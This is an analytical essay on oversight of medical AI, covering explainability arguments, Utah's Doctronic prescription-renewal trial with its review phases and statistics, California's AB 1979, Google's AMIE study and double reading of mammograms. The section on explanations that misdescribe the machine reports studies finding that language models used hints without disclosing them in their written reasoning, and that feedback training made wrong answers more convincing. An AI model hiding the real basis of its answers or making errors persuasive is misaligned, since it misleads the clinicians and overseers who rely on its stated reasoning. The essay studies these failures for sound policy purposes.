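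Suppose another program monitors the same patient's record for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sounds an alarm and shows a score of 82 out of 100. The doctor can't tell whether the score reflects a worrying blood test or a mistyped heart rate. She can and should examine the patient, but then she is making her own diagnosis rather than reviewing the basis of the score.

A list of reasons beside the 82 would help her, but it probably wouldn't make the software exempt. The FDA treats sepsis alarms as devices because they give a specific diagnostic output and support urgent decisions. An early warning may still save a life, and a hospital may be right to buy such an alarm. But somebody has to find out beforehand how often the alarm is right, since the doctor will have no time to work it out at the bedside. The collision warnings that pilots must obey at once need the same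 advance check, because pilots have far less time than the doctor.

### The argument for checkable reasoning

The fourth criterion fits a broader view that people should not act on a machine's advice in serious matters unless they can check its basis. The argument for it has three premises. First, professionals who can check the basis will catch errors they would otherwise miss. Second, people are owed reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests. Third, anyone who takes responsibility for a decision must understand the evidence behind it. If all three are true, even an accurate recommendation needs a basis that people can check.

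The idea goes back at least to expert systems, earlier programs that applied rules written by specialists. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) quotes a definition by Swartout from that era, which says that a justification explains why the system's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". The kidney calculation can be justified this way, using principles that any doctor knows.

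The premise about reasons is clearest when the choice belongs to the patient. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, takes an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her the side effects and the system's record of accuracy, but not why this operation is likely to work better for her than the alternatives, which she needs to know to decide. Her decision also depends on what she values, and no prediction can settle that for her.

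A stronger political form of this premise holds that a legitimate state may permit only explainable AI in high-stakes settings, because it owes citizens reasons. Michael Da Silva, a legal scholar, disputes this claim in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He sees two ways to read it. If the state owes citizens an account of how the AI works, the claim faces the same difficulties as every other demand for explainability, beginning with the lack of agreement on what an explanation is. If the state owes them reasons for permitting the AI, a regulator can give those by pointing to rigorous tests, without explaining how the AI works.

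This is a good reply to a demand for mechanisms, but a weaker one to a demand for checkable grounds. "The regulator tested this system and found it accurate" is a reason to permit the system, but the woman with breast cancer can't compare it with her own case and perhaps find it mistaken. She could do that with "your tumour has this feature, and in patients with this feature the smaller operation more often fails".

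On one reading, English law supports the premise about responsibility. Under a 1957 test, English courts do not find a doctor negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since 1997 that opinion must also have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that an AI system's better average performance does not by itself oblige a doctor to use or follow it. On her account, that duty arises only when an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge both the tool before adopting it and each output.

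By contrast, Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz cites, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require machines in some kinds of diagnosis once they were demonstrably superior. If so, a doctor could be negligent for ignoring advice she could not check. Berz answers that the legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably grasp and act on in the circumstances. She adds that opacity should not help whoever controls the records. If a party fails to keep or disclose information within its control, a court may draw an inference against that party.

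### When an explanation helps someone catch an error

Researchers have tested the first premise, that checking catches errors, and the results are discouraging for most kinds of explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system and an explanation of that advice. The review's standard for success is complementary performance, which means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

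This is hard to achieve. Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor reviews them all and corrects 30 of the 100 errors, but she also overturns 45 of the 900 correct recommendations. That leaves 885 correct decisions, 15 fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation. Her review helps only if she can tell the wrong recommendations from the right ones, so scepticism alone isn't enough.

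Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, software claims that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the claim or solve the maze herself. If the software highlights the route, she can trace it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Checking in this way lets her improve on the software even if it is less accurate than she is.

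They list 29 experimental results. In 24 of them, by their classification, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. It usually showed which features had most influenced the system's output, such as highlighted words in a review or a defendant's age and record. In 21 of these 24, people working with the software did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did do better, but they also did so when people saw only the recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanation may have added nothing. In the remaining five results, the explanation did allow verification, and people working with the software outperformed either alone every time.

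The pattern is striking but less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the five successes came from mazes, trivia and questions about texts, where a correct answer is easy to recognise. The medical study on the list, by Sivaraman and colleagues, explained advice on treating sepsis by the importance of each feature, and it was one of the failures. Fok and Weld think most tasks, including medical ones, don't allow easy verification whatever form the explanation takes.

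Explanations can also do harm. In several of the reviewed experiments, people trusted the software more simply because it offered an explanation, and in one case this happened regardless of the explanation's quality. The extra trust lowers the team's accuracy if the software is usually worse than the person, and raises it if the software is usually better. A researcher may mistake that improvement for good oversight.

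Even a checkable explanation may cover only part of what a doctor needs to verify. A highlighted route proves that a maze has a solution, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. Similarly, the doctor can use the calculation to confirm that 250 mg is the right dose of the drug for a patient with poor kidneys, but not that the software considered every other drug or would have warned her of an interaction missing from its database. Radiologists face the same difficulty with tumours that the software hasn't marked.

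Fluent language models may make all this harder, because they can produce arguments for wrong answers. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, which found that training a model on human feedback can make its incorrect answers more convincing to human evaluators on complex questions and programming tasks. They also cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and others, in which AI improved management consultants' speed and quality on many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. A patient's chart may give doctors more to check against than a business case gives consultants, but the consultants were also professionals working in their own field, and their skill did not prevent these errors.

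### Explanations that misdescribe the machine

Many explanations of medical AI are reconstructions. A model too complicated for anyone to follow makes the decision, and a second method produces an explanation that only approximates the model's outputs. Babic and colleagues, whom HealthExec quotes in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, distinguish this from interpretable AI, which uses a transparent function to make the decision.

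A typical case is the heat map, which is meant to colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. Holm, drawing on Ghassemi and colleagues, makes two objections. The map highlights areas of the scan without showing what the system detected there, and a doctor will tend to assume that it detected whatever she sees herself. The colours may also have no causal connection with the actual reasons for the output, so she may wrongly believe that she understands the system.

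Holm replies that an approximation can still explain. The ideal gas law describes no real gas exactly, but it helps people understand how gases behave. The Hastings Center Report article *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* also argues that approximations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. But physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, and a doctor looking at a heat map seldom has comparable knowledge of its limits. Holm concedes that the explanations do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models, but thinks they may eventually.

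Language models raise the problem in a new form, because they can write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not show how they reached the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by giving models hints to the answers. According to Konrad and colleagues, Chen's team found that the models often used a hint without revealing it in their written reasoning. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a model that adopts the diagnosis suggested in a referral letter, then justifies it from the symptoms without mentioning the letter.

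Inspecting a model's internals doesn't reliably establish the basis for its recommendation either. Konrad and colleagues report a 2026 study by Basu and others, in a clinical setting, that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well the researchers could detect hazard information in the model's internal representations and how well its outputs reflected that information. The model's answer could therefore fail to reflect relevant information that was present in its internal representations.

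These findings matter more to an investigator, who needs an accurate account of the system's reasoning, than to a doctor, who only needs grounds she can check. The kidney calculation would be just as useful to her if a language model had guessed 250 mg and worked out the arithmetic afterwards. Fok and Weld call faithfulness to the system's real reasoning largely irrelevant for this purpose.

Checking each step of a recommendation may not be enough. A model that works backwards from its answer can include the facts that support that answer and leave out the one that doesn't, and each step will still be correct when checked. The doctor would have to notice what was missing. So the FDA's advice that software should not omit material information and should flag gaps in the patient's data is at least as important as its advice on describing the algorithm.

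### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers and doctors think it is a mistake to demand explanations. They argue that a doctor may rely on a system that has passed proper trials without knowing why it makes a particular recommendation. Holm calls this the Validation View and cites London and Ghassemi and colleagues for its main argument, that medicine already uses many black boxes. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that they work.

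Insisting on explanations may also lead to deaths. If the most accurate systems are the hardest to explain, a hospital that rejects them will make more mistakes, and critics have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against that charge. The harm depends largely on how much accuracy is lost in a given task, and on whether doctors would follow an opaque system's advice often enough to benefit from it. Holm mentions research in which clinicians hesitated to use accurate systems because they wanted to know the reasons for the advice.

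The analogy with drugs holds quite well for a narrow prediction that can be tested against later outcomes, but it fails when the software's input changes from patient to patient. A tablet has the same contents for everyone, while a recommendation depends on the patient's record, which may contain the wrong weight. A trial, like a Canadian peer review, can estimate how many such mistakes to expect, but it can't identify which patients they will affect.

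Holm defends explanations but accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a validated system on its accuracy alone. He requires more where the doctor and patient have to decide together. Da Silva likewise defends unexplained AI only for tools that have passed rigorous performance tests, and is most confident about lower-risk ones. Their positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, found a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

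### Whether doctors meet the same standard

Doctors' reasoning can also be opaque. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and find her reasons afterwards, and few hospitals would refuse her help for that reason. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people sometimes demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, and asked whether this is a double standard. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnostic and predictive tasks where statistical methods often do better.

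The objection is fair against anyone who wants a complete account of how the software works, since no doctor could give one of her own brain. It is weaker against the fourth criterion. Hospitals expect a doctor to point to the scan, the blood test or the guideline when a colleague challenges her, and the FDA asks for roughly the same from software. The reasons given by a doctor or a model may be rationalisations, but a colleague can check them against the chart.

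There are also reasons to treat software and doctors differently. A colleague can ask a doctor a follow-up question, and can expect her to notice if a patient looks far too heavy for the weight on the chart. Konrad and colleagues stress that societies can't inspect a surgeon's thinking but don't trust her blindly either. She has passed examinations and worked under supervision, and she can be sued or lose her licence. Software has no such safeguards unless somebody builds equivalents. Until then, a hospital that asks more of the software than of the surgeon is making up for their absence.

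Another reason for a stricter standard is that one flaw in a widely sold product can affect many patients. That supports more testing before launch, but it isn't obviously a reason to demand more explanation of each decision.

### Verifying the system instead of explaining it

Konrad and colleagues base their approach to regulation on the comparison with surgeons. They accept that research into a model's internal workings is valuable, but they reject the demand that permission to use the system depend on it, which they call the open-box fallacy. They propose six conditions instead. Permission should cover a specific use, outsiders should be able to check the system's outputs, somebody should monitor it after launch, and a named party should answer for it. Affected people should be able to contest its decisions, and there should be a procedure for withdrawing it, with triggers set in advance.

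They score each condition as 1 if the deployment meets and documents it, and 0 if it doesn't. A deployment's overall score is the lowest of the six:

overall score = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

One zero therefore blocks the deployment, however well it scores on the rest. They don't use an average because it would let a company make up for having no monitoring with excellent test results. They also rate existing regimes more loosely, as high, medium or low. They rate US medicine high for limiting systems to specific uses and for letting people check outputs, as in the FDA's fourth criterion. They rate it low for monitoring because so few approved devices come with a plan to study them in use.

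The proposal is a position paper, and nobody has shown that hospitals which met all six conditions would harm fewer patients. A score of 0 or 1 also leaves out a lot, since a written monitoring plan may detect nothing. But the proposal corrects a weakness in the American exemption. Software that lets doctors check its reasons can avoid the FDA's review before launch, which leaves the checking to doctors who see one case at a time and would probably miss a pattern such as slightly excessive doses for frail patients.

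Konrad and colleagues would still have somebody check the outputs, so the practical dispute is about how to do it. The best available check for a sepsis alarm or a scan may be a trial that counts errors over thousands of patients. But a doctor can check a recommended dose herself in about a minute, and she should have the means to do so.

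## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions without a doctor. The company Doctronic supplies the software, and for now its own doctors check each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If those checks go well, the doctors will review renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually they will review at most a small sample.

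Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements for the trial and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah could waive only its own rules, so Doctronic remains subject to federal law. The FDA's test of whether a doctor can check the basis of a recommendation would be little help here, because in the later phases no doctor sees the recommendation before the pharmacy does.

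### What the software may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The drug must be on an approved list of about 190, which includes contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

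A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. The software asks her why she takes the drug, whether it still works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about her other medicines and any laboratory tests she should have had. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. The company charges $4 for this, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

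The software must pass the case to a doctor if the records show a newer dose, the information conflicts or the case is too complex. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic must tell pharmacists which renewals came from the AI.

A licensed clinician's name can still appear on a renewal that no clinician has examined. The state has agreed not to enforce its conduct rules against a Doctronic clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or other health professionals. In the later phases, the clinician's name is purely a sign-off, since nobody expects the clinician to have seen the case.

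### From approving every renewal to checking a sample

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | When doctors review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | All |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | All |
| 3 | Everyone later | Afterwards, each month | 5–10% |

Under the signed agreement, doctors in Phase 1 check prescriptions for the first 250 patients "processed through the system", whatever drugs they take. Spread over about 190 drugs, that is little more than one patient per drug. Becker's Hospital Review, relaying a report by Politico, says instead that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would be a much more demanding test, because the approved list has at least nine classes and doctors would have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list was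 free of advance review.

Accounts of Phase 2 also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review every one. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the state could adopt 10% sampling without negotiating a new agreement. That would cut Phase 2 reviews from about 1,000 to about 100.

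The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor. It doesn't set a score the software must reach before the next phase. State officials have said the software must show "consistent safety" in Phase 1, which leaves them to decide what counts as consistent.

The trial was still in Phase 1 about seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement runs for 12 months from 24 October 2025, and the state may extend it once, by up to another 12. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies in such trials to announce the current phase and the dates of any changes in a public quarterly report, according to its general guidance, *Regulatory Relief Process*.

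### What the May 2026 figures show

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the escalation appropriate in 69% of them and overly cautious in 31%. Fierce Healthcare warns that the sample was small. At those rates, 1,000 requests would divide like this:

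| What the software did | Cases | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Escalated to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought it overly cautious) |

The doctor and the software would therefore agree in 848 of the 1,000 cases. Both favour renewal nearly three-quarters of the time, so they would agree in about 607 cases by chance alone. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.848 − 0.607) / (1 − 0.607), or 0.61. This figure is rough because it treats every request for more information as a decision against renewal. It is well above the 0.26 that Forster and colleagues found among physicians rating adverse events, but those physicians judged the cases independently. Utah's reviewers were responding to the software's recommendations, so automation bias may account for some of the agreement.

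Doctronic supplied the reviewers. They may have been conscientious, but Doctronic needs good agreement figures to reach the phases where it no longer needs most of their work. Someone with no stake in the result should check a sample of the cases.

The state also reported a more favorable figure. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. This method can only raise the score, because the 655 cases that the first doctor approved got no second review, and a second doctor might have questioned some of them. A fairer test would send a random sample of all 720 cases to a second reviewer who didn't know the first one's answer.

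In slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The second doctor sided with the software in about 43 of the 65 disputed cases, so the doctors themselves disagreed a good deal about when to ask for more information. Matching their rate of agreement is a sensible standard if the doctors are careful, but it doesn't show which renewals were safe.

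High agreement is as hard to interpret as a low override rate, and can even be a sign of poor review. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are dangerous and the rest are fine. Reviewers who catch all 20 agree with the software 98% of the time. Reviewers who catch only 10 agree 99% of the time, and reviewers who approve everything unread agree 100% of the time. Doctronic could test its reviewers by adding deliberately faulty recommendations to the queue, with safeguards to stop them reaching a pharmacy, and counting how many the doctors reject.

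The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate on the information that the software had gathered, so even careful reviewers couldn't find problems which that information didn't reveal. A Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) memo of 6 May lists what dispensing records may leave out, including recent blood tests, a new diagnosis and a pregnancy. Suppose a man on metformin, a common diabetes drug, had a blood test last month that showed failing kidneys. If he doesn't mention it, the software will wrongly classify the renewal as appropriate, and the doctor may agree.

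Doctronic's other well-known figure comes from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Utah's Department of Commerce has said that the software's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, a finding that critics say was not peer-reviewed. The company's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations, in which the treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Success in urgent care is weak evidence about renewals, because an urgent-care patient usually has a new complaint, while the danger in a renewal is often that something has changed unnoticed since the last one.

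There is some direct evidence on safety. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated the software's disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside firm that tried to trick the software found weaknesses, but the state thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. None of this evidence came from following up patients, which would be the best way to find a bad renewal that everyone had approved.

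### What 250 clean reviews can prove

Suppose Phase 1 ends with 250 renewals, one per patient, and no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, and the errors are independent of one another, then

chance of no errors in n cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 250 and p = 1.2%, a system would still have about a 5% chance of getting through Phase 1 without a serious error. The perfect record therefore rules out error rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Statisticians use the shortcut 3/n for this limit, which here is 3/250. If the system went on to issue 100,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors.

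A rarer fault would probably not appear. If an error occurs once in 2,000 cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in 250 cases is 1 − (1,999/2,000)²⁵⁰, or about 12%. Over the 1,250 patients of the first two phases, the chance rises to 46%.

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance of seeing a 1-in-2,000 error at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
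| 250 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 46% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 95% |

Doctors would have to review about 6,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing such an error. In Phase 3, they check only 5–10% of renewals, so the system would issue 60,000 to 120,000 before they had reviewed that many. By then, the error would have affected about 30 to 60 patients. Sampling at this rate can show whether the system is getting worse overall, but it detects rare errors slowly.

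These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers notice every error in the cases they review. If they notice half, a perfect record over 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 2.4%, and the chance of catching the 1-in-2,000 fault in Phase 1 drops to 6%.

They also treat all drugs alike. If only three of the 250 patients take a particular blood thinner and all three renewals go well, the true error rate for that drug could be as high as 63%, by the same 95% standard. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the grounds for thinking it is lower have to come from outside the trial. This is the best argument for the per-class version of Phase 1 that Politico described. The state could keep the total number of reviews manageable by making Phase 1 longer for the riskiest drugs and ending it early for antihistamines.

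The arithmetic also applies only if the system stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its escalations too cautious. This may well help patients, but the extra approvals would come from cases the software used to pass to a doctor. Those cases are probably riskier than average, and the earlier record contains no approvals of that kind. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

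Nobody has a good figure for how often doctors make errors in renewals, so even a reliable error rate for the software couldn't be compared with theirs. If doctors err in 2% of renewals, for example, software that errs in 1.2% is an improvement.

### The licensing board's demand for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office on 20 April, strongly recommending that it suspend the trial immediately. The board, whose members are mostly doctors and physician assistants, learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without it, the board said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also said that people with medical backgrounds should review all such proposals before the trials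 start.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They saw no reason to stop, since a doctor still approved every renewal. They pointed out that the board's role is advisory and complained that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter without first discussing it at a public meeting. They also invited the board to examine the trial's data and comment on future proposals.

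The state's reply answers the claim that patients were in immediate danger well, but it does little to address the board's worry about unsupervised renewals, because the later phases remove the safeguard it relies on. It also doesn't fully address the complaint about consultation. The state arranged a review before launch, but it chose the reviewers itself, as Canadian departments do, and left out the body responsible for judging whether Utah's doctors practise safely.

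The strength of the board's main argument depends on how renewals are handled now. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that doctors often approve refill requests from a queue, with limited attention to the individual patient. Utah's pharmacists are already allowed to dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. If this is the usual practice, software that asks every patient about side effects might improve on it, though not on the careful reassessment the board had in mind.

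But the memo acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her, whereas the software has only a text conversation and a dispensing record. The missing information also matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

Delay can also harm patients. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but he includes the price of the drug, which faster renewals won't change. The trial might prevent some of those deaths, but at three months the state had no robust evidence of any benefit. It had scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later phases.

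### Mello's critique and what Utah changed

In March 2026, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, published a more detailed critique, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. According to Stanford Law School's summary, she credits the trial with meaningful safeguards but objects that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch and no plan for independent evaluation afterwards. She also found no plan to publish Doctronic's own evaluation, although the state had promised in January to share its findings publicly.

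Accountability was also unclear, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for errors. Patients might lose a reason to see a doctor. Some doctors let a prescription run out so that the patient has to come in, then use the visit to check for other problems. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) adds that the original prescriber may not know that Doctronic has renewed a prescription. The company updates the Surescripts record but leaves it to the patient to tell the doctor.

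TechTarget reports that Mello is also concerned about what she calls scope creep, where the maker may substantially change a system after a customer has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. Pavelle has said he hopes to add drugs to the list once the system has proved safe, including diabetes treatments that Doctronic left out because patients inject them. A good record with blood pressure tablets wouldn't show that the software can handle those treatments.

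The state has acted on several of these points. It started an independent evaluation, which includes checking the data Doctronic reports, and set up a working group with the licensing board. Mello now appears on the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

In the May memo, the office also proposed removing a clause in Doctronic's terms under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It wanted to lift a cap on damages that limited each claim to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It thought the company was exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which doctors can be sued.

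The office also proposed removing flecainide, which controls an irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the software would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and pass the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients on these drugs would also need a doctor's visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. These precautions are sensible, but they seem inconsistent with the memo's statement that the list already excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

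The office was less strict about medical records. Critics wanted Doctronic to see a patient's full record, or have a doctor speak to the patient, before renewing anything. The office instead recommended that the company urge patients to share their records or take a free remote appointment, but let them refuse both if they gave a reason. It reasonably argued that a strict rule would shut out many of the people the trial is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah's adults have no regular primary care provider. It also argued that a strict rule would add little safety because doctors still review every renewal, but this argument applies only during Phase 1.

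### Later trials in Utah

Utah has applied lessons from the dispute to its newer trials. The state now sends proposals to independent clinical experts and to the licensing board's working group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved August AI, whose software will refill existing prescriptions under a similar phased review.

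Another company, Nolla Health, went further than renewals and began offering new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, then reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they go out. After that, a physician reviews a sample of at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

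If software makes no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be alarming for blood thinners. Nolla's software can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so the shorter test is easier to defend. The amount of advance review should depend on how much an error would harm the patient, and a fixed number of cases, such as 250, makes sense only for drugs of similar risk.

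### A doctor's approval in California

California's Assembly Bill 1979, in force from 1 January 2027, bars AI from performing licensed clinical functions independently, which keeps a licensed person in the process permanently. Doctronic's Phase 3, in which most renewals never reach a doctor, would presumably be illegal there.

But the California law sets no minimum review for approvals that a clinician gives in batches. If a doctor approves a queue of 60 proposed renewals in ten minutes, she spends an average of ten seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read the patient's list of medicines. The software has probably made most of these decisions, even though they are formally the doctor's, and its maker can point to her signature if one goes wrong.

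If Doctronic's doctors take their time, Utah's first phase may therefore provide better review than California's permanent rule. Utah's third phase clearly provides less review than California's rule. A regulator could close part of the gap in California by recording how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they change the software's proposal. Neither measure would prove that clinicians thought about their cases, but an average of ten seconds per case would suggest that they hadn't thought enough.

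### Google's test of doctors who edit an AI's draft

Google researchers tested a more demanding form of oversight in *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They adapted AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients by text chat, to take a medical history without giving the patient any individual diagnosis or advice. This version, called guardrailed AMIE, then writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a treatment plan for a primary care doctor. The doctor can edit the draft before any of it reaches the patient, and remains responsible for the decision.

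The researchers compared the system with two groups of clinicians who did the same job under the same restrictions. One group was made up of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision, and the other of primary care doctors. The study was randomised and blinded, and actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. In each group, a supervising primary care doctor then reviewed the draft.

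Guardrailed AMIE took better histories than either human group, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans. Supervising doctors also reached better final decisions when they edited its drafts than when they edited the human groups' drafts. But the study mainly compares drafts from different sources, so the advantage may come more from the quality of the drafts than from the doctors' corrections. It gives less reason to be confident that a supervisor would correct a bad draft before it harmed a patient.

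The researchers acknowledge that the human groups were also at a disadvantage. Clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice, so the study probably underestimates how well they work in ordinary practice. The researchers also found that reviewing the system's work took a doctor less time than conducting a whole consultation, but this comparison is weaker than the others because the consultation times came from earlier research.

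## Breast screening with AI in place of a second radiologist

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray that can show breast cancer before a woman notices anything wrong. If they disagree about recalling her for more tests, a third radiologist decides, or several discuss the case. This double reading is a form of peer review before acceptance. It takes a lot of radiologists' time, and radiologists are in short supply, so health services would like to give part of the work to software.

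### How double reading works

Germany uses a strict form of double reading, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and they recall the woman only if the suspicion remains. Of the roughly 462,000 screenings in the study, 11.8% went to a conference and 4.2% ended in a recall. The second reader provides another chance to notice a cancer, and the conference removes many of the readers' false alarms.

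The Swedish region of Skåne uses a looser version of double reading, in which the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes this practice and cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. Double reading still misses some cancers. In studies that looked back at old images, 20–30% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

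### What a second reader adds

Suppose that each radiologist, working alone, misses 20% of cancers. Suppose also that their misses are unrelated, and that a cancer is found whenever either of them flags it. The chance that both miss it is then

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

Now let the second radiologist see the first one's verdict. When it is a wrong all-clear, she goes along with it half the time. The other half, she reads the scan as if she hadn't seen the verdict and misses 20% of cancers as before. The chance that both miss the cancer becomes

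0.20 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.12, or 12%

The first radiologist misses 200 of 1,000 cancers. An independent colleague catches 160 of those, but a deferential one catches only 80. The same arithmetic applies to the EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a face match.

Two readers aren't fully independent even when the second can't see the first's verdict, because some tumours are hard for everyone to see. If each reader misses 5% of the easy half of cancers and 35% of the hard half, each misses 20% overall, but about 6% of all cancers are missed by both, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

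The real gain from double reading looks closer to what a deferential second reader would add than an independent one. In the example, an independent second reader raises the number of cancers found by 20%, from 800 to 960, and a deferential one by 10%, to 880. Swedish double reading finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so a gain of 0.44 per 1,000 is also about 10%. This only suggests that second readers defer, because shared blind spots and consensus meetings that dismiss real tumours would also reduce the gain.

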